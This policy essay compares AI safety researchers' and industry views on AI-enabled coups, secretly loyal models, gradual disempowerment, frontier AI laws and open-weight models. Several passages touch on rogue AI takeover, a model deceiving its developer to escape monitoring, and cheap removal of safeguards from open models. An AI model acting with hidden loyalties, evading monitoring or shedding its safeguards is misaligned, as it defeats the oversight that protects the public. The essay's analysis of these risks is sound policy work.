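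The name comes from the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Rulers who get their money from oil don't need a productive population. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies reached shares like those, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

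Drago and Laine's own examples show that the curse is not inevitable. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, just over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had one autocratic ruler for decades. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's rate fell only from 263 to 109. They cite research that attributes welfare states like Oman's to rulers' fear of revolt. Norway did better still, because it was a stable democracy with little corruption before it found oil.

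They doubt that fear of revolt would restrain a ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones, so they put more hope in democracy. Democracies already spend heavily on retired people, who mostly vote but no longer work, so economic usefulness isn't the only thing that protects citizens. But current workers pay for much of that spending, and it is unclear how much voters could get from a government whose revenue came from a few AI companies with influence of their own. Davidson shares the worry, and told 80,000 Hours that an empowered and healthy population would no longer matter to a country's competitiveness.

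Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, go further and argue that people could lose control without anyone seizing it. Companies that keep humans in charge would lose to companies that let AI decide, and governments and culture would face similar pressure. Competition drives this process, so more AI companies would not stop it and might speed it up. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

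### Remedies compared with industry's

Davidson and colleagues and 80,000 Hours propose similar remedies. The table compares the main ones with statements from a16z, Zuckerberg and the open-weights letter.

| Subject | What these researchers want | What industry opponents of safety rules say |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers must report what their models can do, including models they use only internally | a16z would require basic facts, such as a model's intended use and release date |
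| Audits | Independent auditors check weights, training data and code for hidden loyalties | a16z accepts federal tests for dangerous capabilities, but warns about the cost of compliance |
| Government use | Government AI must follow the law and must not serve a party | Zuckerberg warns of government tyranny and wants private agents for citizens |
| Suppliers | Governments buy military AI from several independent developers | The open-weights letter warns against single points of failure |
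| Access | Wide where it is safe; otherwise several trusted bodies share it | The letter opposes "premature restrictions" on open models |
| Company leaders | Security rules bind even the chief executive | a16z relies on competition and existing law |

Safety researchers and industry opponents of regulation agree most on the need for more than one AI supplier, since both fear a single controller. The coup report advises governments to avoid one centralized AI project unless other dangers make it necessary. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson suggests that one company's AI could operate a military robot while another company's AI had the power to shut it down, so that a plotter would have to corrupt both.

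These researchers also agree that most AI should be widely available, but industry's supporters of open weights tend to treat wider access as safer in general. Davidson and colleagues think it depends on the capability, and that the worst case is for only one person to have a dangerous one. If nobody has it, nobody can use it for a coup, provided the safeguards hold. Several institutions that have it can watch each other. Giving it to everyone removes a plotter's advantage but also gives the capability to terrorists.

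They would therefore share different capabilities with different people. Strategic advice would usually go to the public. Hacking tools would go first to the people who secure critical systems, under the supervision of several parties, and later to more people. Several government bodies would oversee military capabilities, which the public would not get. Zuckerberg's plan to give the government unfinished models for repairing its systems resembles the proposal for hacking tools, but the researchers' version includes more safeguards against the government itself, such as giving legislators from all major parties information about what AI can do and how officials use it.

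Open weights would help with one part of this plan, because publishing a model prevents its developer from having exclusive access to it. But the coup report also recommends training models to refuse to help with coups, and anyone who downloads a model can remove that training. The developer may still have more chips than everyone else, as Amodei argues, and may have a better model that it hasn't released.

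Unreleased models are also why these researchers want mandatory disclosure. a16z would punish harmful use and leave development alone, but a chief executive could have a model trained to have a secret loyalty before any customer used it. Punishment is also a poor deterrent for people plotting a coup, since they may control the prosecutors if they succeed. Employees, legislators and outside experts therefore need to see what a company has built before a coup happens, and whistleblower protections help for the same reason. Anthropic's June plan for published risk reports and outside evaluators is closer to this position than a16z's, though the four risks it would have companies test for do not include a coup.

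a16z would object that startups can't afford the audits. That objection is weaker here than against broad safety rules, because a plotter needs AI far ahead of everyone else's, so a law could apply only to the few leading developers. The duties would still hamper those developers, because inspecting weights and training data exposes trade secrets, and requiring several people to approve access to a powerful model slows research. The coup report acknowledges that burdensome safeguards are less likely to survive, and recommends research into less burdensome ones.

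Industry opponents of safety rules sometimes warn about company leaders. Sacks and Baker fear what Anthropic might do with its power, and Zuckerberg fears a lab that keeps its best model for itself. Their remedies would mainly restrain other companies by strengthening those companies' competitors. The coup report also recommends restraining a company from within, through an independent board, logs of how executives use powerful models, and divided control over training. These measures would apply to Meta and OpenAI as much as to Anthropic.

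### Disagreements among these researchers

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to spread advanced AI or stop it. Drago and Laine want to spread it and favor open weights, partly because free models keep prices down. They also want tools that make human workers more productive, so people stay useful for longer. They oppose locking down the labs, which they call the most likely way to bring on the intelligence curse.

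They criticize PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. As they describe its proposal, a global body would decide who could train any model with more than a billion parameters, a threshold below the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They note that PauseAI concedes that centralizing AI could create a single point of failure.

Drago and Laine expect that an AI catastrophe would lead to demands for emergency powers, so they want to prevent one by making society harder to attack. They propose that governments pay for better defenses against pandemics and hacking, and require companies that make DNA to verify their customers. This goes further than industry's usual case for open models, because they think wide access needs such defenses to be safe.

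Much of the disagreement depends on how fast AI could improve itself. If progress is fairly gradual, a rogue AI would face many other capable systems, so spreading AI would make a takeover harder. If one system could improve itself very quickly, the others would be too weak to stop it, and each additional developer would make it more likely that someone builds such a system. Drago and Laine think gradual progress is more likely. Someone who expects rapid self-improvement can share all their fears about concentrated power and still want a halt.

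A milder dispute is over whether a single project should develop the most advanced AI. Such a project would have no domestic rival to race against and could spend more time on safety, but someone plotting to seize power would need to capture only one organization. Davidson says on AXRP that several regulated projects would probably be safest. He adds that a carefully designed central project could still improve on the present situation, because so little now constrains either the companies or a president who demands AI without safeguards.

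Government oversight involves a similar trade-off. 80,000 Hours warns that it could make a coup by a company harder but one by officials easier, and that publicity about the danger could backfire. Baker raised the same problem when he objected to leaving AI to politicians. The researchers propose dividing oversight among legislators, courts and outside auditors as well as the executive branch.

Even a rule that AI must obey the law has critics. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, points out that the United States began with an illegal act, and that a perfectly obedient AI army might make a bad government permanent. Davidson agrees that this is a difficulty. Once AI runs the army, its training will already have determined whose side it takes in a constitutional crisis, so he wants people to think carefully about that choice before they automate the army.

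## Do safety laws fall on small companies and open models?

a16z and Sacks say that safety laws squeeze small companies and open models out of AI. Amodei says legislators have written the laws to spare smaller developers. The text of the laws can settle a good part of this.

California's SB 1047, the bill that started the argument, never took effect. The version that the legislature passed in August 2024 covered developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Salaries and data purchases did not count toward that amount, which answers one of the questions Midha had asked two months earlier. The bill had no revenue test, so a startup with one expensive model and no customers would have had the same duties as Google.

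Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the state bills that followed the veto put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly in response to the controversy. California's SB 53 was the first to become law. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill that measured a developer's size by its spending on computing, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought it close to California's law. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the Illinois act appears to be the third part of a deliberately coordinated set.

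| Law or bill | Who has the main duties | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, be able to shut the model down, hire a yearly auditor, report incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it, summarize risk assessments, report incidents within 15 days |
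| RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | The same as in California | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, July 2026 version) | Developers above 10^26 operations with $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework, register, hire a yearly auditor, report incidents within 72 hours |

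*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors light regulation, compares the three enacted laws. It describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. None of the three laws makes a developer wait for permission to release a model. California's law lets a company publish its report on the day of release, so Appenzeller's argument about startups waiting six months for approval doesn't apply to it.

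### What smaller developers still owe

Amodei has said that SB 53 exempts every company with less than $500 million in revenue. This is true of the expensive duties but not of the law as a whole. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. A developer becomes a "large frontier developer" only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

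Every frontier developer, including one with no revenue at all, must do the following:

- Publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions, along with a way to contact the company.
- Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
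- Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.
- Let employees who handle safety incidents report serious dangers without retaliation, and tell them about this right.

Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. They must summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, send the state a summary of risks from internal use (normally every three months), and give employees a way to report concerns anonymously.

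Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A small company that never published its report would be breaking the law, but the statute sets no fine for that. Its employees could still sue it if it retaliated against them.

It would be more accurate for Amodei to say that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from almost all of its expensive requirements. The short report is also similar to the disclosures a16z proposes in its own roadmap.

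Most startups that use AI are nowhere near training a model with 10^26 operations. Appenzeller puts the speed of a leading chip at four quadrillion operations per second. If we assume for illustration that the chip runs at 40% of that speed and rents for $3 an hour, a training run of this size takes about 17 million chip-hours and costs about $50 million. A team of seven people without a lawyer could pay for that only if it had a lot of money from investors.

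A revenue threshold can exempt companies that have little revenue but a lot of money. A June 2026 discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have applied one even to its basic "frontier developer" category. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists this among the draft's differences from the three state laws. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) calls it the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company SSI had a valuation of $32 billion. Under the draft, a lab like SSI could have trained frontier models for years without any duties under it. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, dropped the revenue test for its basic duties.

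California's law has a smaller version of the same gap. A lab with billions in funding but no sales does not have to publish a safety framework, and if it never releases a model, it does not have to publish a report either. A revenue test that protects startups will also protect labs like this one, unless legislators add a test based on spending.

### Companies just above the line

Suppose, for illustration, that a law's main duties cost each covered company $10 million a year.

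| Yearly revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $499 million | $0 | 0% |
| $500 million (just over the line) | $10 million | 2% |
| $5 billion | $10 million | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | $10 million | 0.02% |

Midha's "regressive tax" is real here, but the startups with no lawyer that a16z usually describes pay nothing. As under Anthropic's June plan, the newest covered company bears the heaviest burden for its size. Here it pays a hundred times the share that a company with $50 billion pays.

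The threshold also creates a jump in costs. If this company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it has to grow from $500 million to $550 million before it is as well off as it was just below the line. A slow-growing company might put off a sale or two to stay under. This probably doesn't matter much in AI, where the company a16z uses as an example reached $500 million in about 15 months and would add another $50 million within a few more months. Because the threshold is based on the previous year's revenue, a growing company also has some time to prepare. Still, legislators could soften the jump by phasing in the most expensive duties, such as outside audits, between $500 million and a few billion.

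The $10 million figure is invented, and the real cost of SB 53 could be much lower. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* describes the state's approach as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later rules. The statute says the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, so their added cost is mostly for making their documents consistent, filing them and having lawyers check them. The newest covered company may have no framework to start from, in which case its added cost would be higher than theirs in dollars as well as in share of revenue.

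SB 53's main duties have applied since January 2026, so companies now know what they have spent on them. a16z could ask companies it has invested in for figures, and Anthropic could publish its own. Even a rough count of staff hours from one company just above the law's threshold would be better evidence than the general claims both sides make. It would be little help in estimating costs in Illinois, though, because an independent audit adds an outside auditor's fee every year.

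### Open models and the people who modify them

Exempting small companies does not help them if the law discourages large ones from releasing open models. Critics of SB 1047 argued that its shutdown and liability provisions would do this.

The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but in the version the legislature passed, this applied only to training runs and to copies the developer controlled. If it had applied to every copy of a model, nobody could have published weights, because a developer can't switch off a model on someone else's computer.

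The complaint about liability is stronger. Under SB 1047, someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on responsibility for it. Below that level, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that modified versions would not cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

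Removing a model's safeguards costs far less than $10 million, so the developer of an open model would have stayed responsible for the kind of modification that worries people most, even though it could not have prevented it. The bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee of safety. A developer would have had a good defense if it had tested its model and found no serious danger, but a poor one if the tests had shown that the model gave real help with biological weapons. People who think such a model should stay private will see this as the bill working properly, while those who think wide access is safer will see it as a ban on the most capable open models. The bill's text supports both descriptions, and the two sides disagree about how dangerous it is to release these models.

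SB 53 imposes no such duty. It treats releasing weights as one way to "deploy" a model, so a developer has to publish the same report whether it sells access or gives the model away. The law does not forbid releasing a dangerous model or make the developer liable for what others do with it. Its security provision mentions only "unreleased model weights", which avoids the uncertainty in Anthropic's June plan about weights that a company intends to publish.

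The law is less clear about startups that build on someone else's model. Under one clause, the computing total includes the original training run as well as later fine-tuning. Read alone, that clause could make a startup a frontier developer the first time it fine-tuned a large open model. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used" or intends to use. If a startup downloads a model that took 3×10^26 operations to train and adds 10^23 of its own, it has used about a thousandth of the threshold. On this reading, which seems the better one, the startup is not covered and does not need to know how much computing power the original developer used. That would answer Appenzeller's objection about companies that build on open models, though a single sentence in the statute could have removed the doubt.

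SB 53 could leave developers somewhat cautious even without liability. It keeps other laws in place, so a plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case might use a large developer's published summary of a model's risks against it. Closed developers have the same problem, but they can respond to a warning by restricting the model, which open developers cannot do. A cautious legal department might therefore advise against publishing weights. The effect would be modest compared with SB 1047's, and a company that already faces negligence law would have much of this worry without SB 53.

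Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer in August 2026, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect. This is weak evidence that the law does not deter open releases, because its duties for new models would not apply if Meta trained Glimmer with fewer than 10^26 operations. Better evidence would come from a large developer that prepared an open release above that threshold and then either went ahead or cited SB 53 as its reason for stopping.

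### How compute thresholds age

Legislators usually define frontier models by training compute because developers can estimate it before training starts. Third Way's *what are frontier ai models* compares training compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition imposes unnecessary regulation on fairly harmless models.

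a16z's "time bomb" objection is that cheaper chips will make a fixed line too broad, but better algorithms push the other way and make it too narrow. Carnegie Endowment raised both possibilities in 2025, that thresholds would catch development behind the frontier and that they would miss smaller models trained more efficiently.

By the end of 2026, the threshold of 10^26 training operations already covered too few models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than that to train. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that these included some models that advanced the frontier. The strongest models may still have exceeded the threshold. In the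 forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its Mythos and Fable models having used more.

If even one Claude model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, Anthropic is a large frontier developer under California's law and must publish a framework. But the framework and the release reports have to cover only models above that threshold, so the law did not require Anthropic to report on most of the models it released in 2026, although some were among the best in the world. A competitor that trained just as efficiently and never crossed the threshold would have no obligations under the law, even with $10 billion in revenue.

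SB 1047 would not have covered these models either, because it also required more than 10^26 operations. Its cost test required spending more than $100 million, which buys almost 2×10^26 operations at the prices assumed above and will buy more as chips get cheaper. A law that requires models to meet both a fixed computing threshold and a fixed spending threshold therefore covers less as the technology improves, the opposite of what a16z predicted.

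Davidson and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations in one year would take about 1.1×10^25 two years later, close to the 10^25 threshold that Anthropic has proposed since June 2026. After another two years, that threshold would be about eight times too high to cover a model with the same ability.

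Lowering the compute threshold revives a16z's worry, because a training run of 10^25 operations would cost only about $5 million on the assumptions above, which plenty of startups could afford. A lower threshold is fair to small companies only if the law also has a financial test, as Anthropic's plan does. McCandlish says the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. His claim is weak evidence against the charge that Anthropic only wants rules that burden others, but outsiders can't verify it because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret.

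The secrecy is also a problem for the law. IT之家 reports that McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing went into Claude. If so, a regulator relying on public estimates would have thought the law covered models that it did not.

McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the attack on Hugging Face outside the rules. A lower threshold might not have made the attack reportable, because California's law mostly counts an incident as reportable only if someone dies or is injured, or if a catastrophe causes more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would require a report whenever a developer lost control of a model, even if no harm resulted.

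### Who can move the line

California's legislature expected its definitions to become outdated, so it required the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update them by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consult the open-source community, among others, and consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check. These two considerations favor thresholds based on compute and revenue over tests of what a model can do, because nobody knows a model's abilities for certain until it exists. A law could combine both approaches by using revenue to decide which companies have duties and capability tests to decide which of their models need the most scrutiny.

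The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them. This protects small companies from an agency that keeps extending its own reach, but the line can stay out of date for years. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, and the Canary Institute asked the bill's sponsors to reverse this. A threshold that can only go up protects small developers from the time bomb a16z warned about, but as algorithms improve, more models will fall below the threshold and outside the law.

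Opponents of SB 53 can fairly cite the legislature's statement in it that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". Andreessen predicted that rules would expand, and the legislature acknowledges that this one might. But it ties any expansion to the danger, and an agency can't expand the law alone. If a small company could build a model that helped people make biological weapons, its size would be a poor reason to exempt it.

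### Proposals that go beyond disclosure

The laws in force are fairly easy on small companies partly because they ask for little. Proposals with stronger duties need a closer look.

Massachusetts legislators are considering requiring regular outside evaluations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts a Massachusetts bill among the state measures that show a growing consensus on published safety frameworks. An evaluation costs more than publishing a document, and much of that cost is fixed. If the requirement applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, it would increase the jump in compliance costs at that threshold. If it applied to every developer above 10^26 operations, it would be the first of these state rules to impose a substantial cost on a company without much revenue. An evaluation before an open model's release could cover the original weights and perhaps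 a few likely modifications, but no evaluator could test every version that people might make.

The FRONTIER Act has three levels of requirements. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one of its sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin, as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". In the July version, any developer above 10^26 operations must provide transparency and incident reports. The middle level, shown in the first table, adds an audit and registration. The top level, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending and includes about five companies, adds continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization. A company at the bottom of the middle level has spent $1 billion on AI over three years, so a $10 million audit would cost about 3% of its average annual AI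 spending.

Small developers would still face one serious power. After finding an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier model, including one used internally, for 45 days at first and then for 90. A startup with a single product might not survive 45 days without it. The government would have to prove its case at a quick hearing and lift the order once the danger passed, which would make abuse harder. The order would not apply to copies of a published model that people already had.

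According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go much further by requiring approval before release. a16z's argument about delay applies fully to MONITOR, as does its point that a startup outgrows an exemption just as it begins to compete. A firm deadline for decisions would make waiting less harmful, as would letting startups apply before they finish testing.

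The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. This would be a large intrusion for a small team, though a team that shares its testing work with the government might save some money. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This revives the dispute over SB 1047, because the developer of an open model may not know that someone is running it. Unless the final text specifies who is responsible after someone else modifies or runs a model, large developers will have a good reason to keep their weights private, which will hurt startups that build on open models even if the law exempts them.

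Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, any fixed compute threshold that Congress wrote into the Act would by then be about five times too high for that ability.

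## Do open models spread power?

Unless publishing model weights spreads power, a law that leads developers to keep them private doesn't do the harm that a16z and Zuckerberg fear. People who argue that open models spread power often say these models "democratize" AI, but that word has several meanings.

### Four things that access can spread

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things AI companies mean by "democratizing" AI. Democratizing use means making AI easier for many people to use. Democratizing development means letting more people help build it, for example by modifying existing models. Democratizing profits means spreading the money AI developers make. Democratizing governance means giving people affected by AI a say in how companies use, share and develop it, including what they build next.

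These four aims can conflict. A few pharmaceutical researchers would benefit greatly from an AI tool that discovers drugs, but other people could use the same tool to find new poisons. If voters decided that only licensed laboratories could use it and that everyone should have the resulting medicines, they would be democratically restricting its use and development. Because of such conflicts, Seger and colleagues put governance above the other three.

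Releasing an open model can also concentrate power. When Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, which released an image model for anyone to download, he objected to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such a powerful technology. But Stability AI was also unelected, and it decided on the release by itself.

### What open models have spread

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish its weights by July 27. In tests by the evaluator Arena, K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less.

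K3 was much further behind at hacking, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. They gave models 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. K3 never took over the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

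The lag seems to be getting shorter. The Decoder reports that the British institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the lag at about four months on its own index of capabilities. In September an American developer reported that the newest open model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

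Open models are also cheap. TechRadar's *Chinese AI models threaten US industry by being up to 90% cheaper* gives the maximum saving in its headline, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites an estimate that open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy, along with a finding that closed models still had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Both estimates are older than K3. They suggest that most customers had not switched despite the large potential savings, perhaps because closed models were better or easier to use.

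Some large American companies have switched for part of their work. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation of three of them. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarizes what the companies disclosed:

- Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. They help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
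- DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's and sold it under its own name. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.

All three companies used open models, and Airbnb and Anysphere also modified them. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so open weights moved some profit from companies that make models to companies that use them. This is narrower than what Seger and colleagues mean by democratizing profits, because Airbnb's guests share in the savings only if Airbnb lowers its prices.

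The chairmen see this as a new form of dependence. They say that Chinese developers are running at heavy losses with state support, that new licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They compare the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to set up a $5 billion program to replace.

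The comparison seems too strong, because businesses can often replace this software quickly. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Beijing also can't take back a model already on an American server. But it can withhold the next one, and a company that had planned on free upgrades would then have to pay someone else or fall behind.

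### What stays with a few companies

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West have prominently argued that "open" AI still depends on a few companies. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) reports their argument that even a "maximally open" release doesn't democratize research and development, because that work still requires data centers and privileged access to hardware. The three don't oppose openness itself. Myers West's own organization, the AI Now Institute, cites their work when it says that "meaningful openness" challenges concentrated power.

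*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that publishing a model's weights does not settle who governs the data and compute behind them. Meta's Llama models, for example, came with restrictive licenses and with the code for running them but not for training them (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Someone who downloads such a model can adapt it but can't rebuild it.

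Dependence on software tools seems less serious. Many developers build models with free libraries such as PyTorch, which began at Meta. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that the developers of such libraries learn from their users and decide which features to add next. This gives them some influence over the field, but anyone who disagrees with their decisions can copy the library and change it.

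Chips are harder to copy than models. According to Epoch AI's data, five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If every AI chip ran the same free model, most of the copies would run on those companies' computers. The companies rent out much of this capacity, so they would not direct all of that work, but they could refuse customers or raise prices. Epoch AI warns that its data does not cover every chip, and it compares chips by maximum speed, which may differ from their performance in practice.

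OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
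| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI used less than three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI, but about 1,700 times as much as a university with 1,000 chips would have. If OpenAI published its best model, SpaceXAI could use it to become a serious rival immediately, while the university would gain a very useful tool. Open weights therefore spread power mostly among organizations that already have a lot of chips.

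Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing K3's weights would let companies with spare chips serve those customers.

Control over what is built next has spread least. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) warns that a few companies still set the agenda for open AI and so influence which problems and risks researchers and governments pay attention to. Users can modify the open models they have, but they depend on Alibaba, Meta or Moonshot to release the next one.

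One exception is BLOOM, an open language model that works in 46 languages. More than 1,000 volunteers from around the world built it. The company Hugging Face coordinated the project, and the French government funded it. The volunteers had a say in what they were building and also got a copy of it afterward. But Konwinski estimates that a new frontier model now costs billions of dollars, so a project like BLOOM would need far more public money to compete.

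### Equal weights and unequal compute

Suppose two organizations download the same free model. One has 100 times as much compute as the other, so it can run 1,000,000 agents (copies of the model that carry out tasks on their own) while the other can run 10,000.

This gap matters a lot in cyber operations, because agents can divide up a search. If both organizations are looking for the same unknown flaw in a popular program, and each agent has a one in ten million chance of finding it on any given day, the smaller organization would need about 1,000 days on average and the larger one about 10. The larger one would find the flaw first about 99% of the time. If the larger organization makes the program, it can repair the flaw and protect everyone, including the smaller organization. But if the larger organization is a hostile government, having the same weights doesn't help the smaller one much.

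In research, the advantage is probably less than a hundredfold, since some agents would duplicate each other's work or wait for the same results. If output grew only with the square root of the number of agents, the larger organization would still do 10 times as much research, finishing a year of the smaller one's work in about five weeks. It could then use what it learned to train a better model and keep it private, so the two organizations would not have equally capable models for long.

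A hundred of the smaller organizations could match the larger one if they worked together. Open weights make this easier, because they can all run the same model and share their improvements. They would still have to agree on what to work on and trust each other with the results, which is difficult for competing companies and for governments with secrets.

The gap in how many agents different owners can run hardly matters for personal use. A tenant who wants help understanding a lease needs only one agent, and the answer will be much the same whether the agent's owner runs ten thousand others or a million. Most people don't own a computer that could run a model as large as K3, but they can rent one or use a smaller model.

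A university can look for hidden flaws in a published model with far fewer chips than it took to train the model, although some experiments will be too expensive.

A customer who wants to leave a supplier needs only enough compute for its own work. Lee and colleagues studied discussions in r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run open models on their own machines. Members valued reliability, privacy and control over the model, but complained that the software was hard to learn and that closed models performed better. The members are enthusiasts and the posts end in January 2025, so they aren't typical of today's customers. But the posts do show that open weights have benefits that depend little on matching OpenAI's computing power. Lee and colleagues also cite research finding that users of open models switch whenever a better one appears, so the developer of any single model has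 little power over them.

The argument that open models make customers more independent is therefore much stronger than the argument that they prevent one organization from dominating the others. An organization with 10,000 agents can't hold back one with a million, but the smaller organization could still do serious damage to a hospital that has no agents.

### Safeguards and recall

That damage is the main drawback of publishing weights. CAISI, the American testing body, notes that people who run an open model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee says that getting around the safeguards on Zhipu's newest model would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An attacker may not need to spend that, since K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the government test. The committee also cites public reports that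 an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks in the fall of 2026 used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

Developers can't recall published weights, and attackers have no reason to switch to a safer version released later. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues concluded that sharing AI openly had so far done much more good than harm, but that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists more competition and wider participation among the benefits of open weights, but treats the release of each frontier model as a separate decision.

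### Staged and supervised access

A developer has several options between keeping a model secret and publishing it. It can let people use the model only through an app, let them connect their own software to it, or let them fine-tune it on the developer's computers. In a staged release, the developer offers increasingly powerful versions and waits after each one to see how people use or misuse it. It can also give auditors and researchers deeper access under supervision.

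Fine-tuning on the developer's computers lets customers modify the model a good deal, and supervised research lets researchers inspect it. But neither lets a customer keep the model after a dispute with the developer, so people who want open weights as protection against a supplier lose the benefit they care about most.

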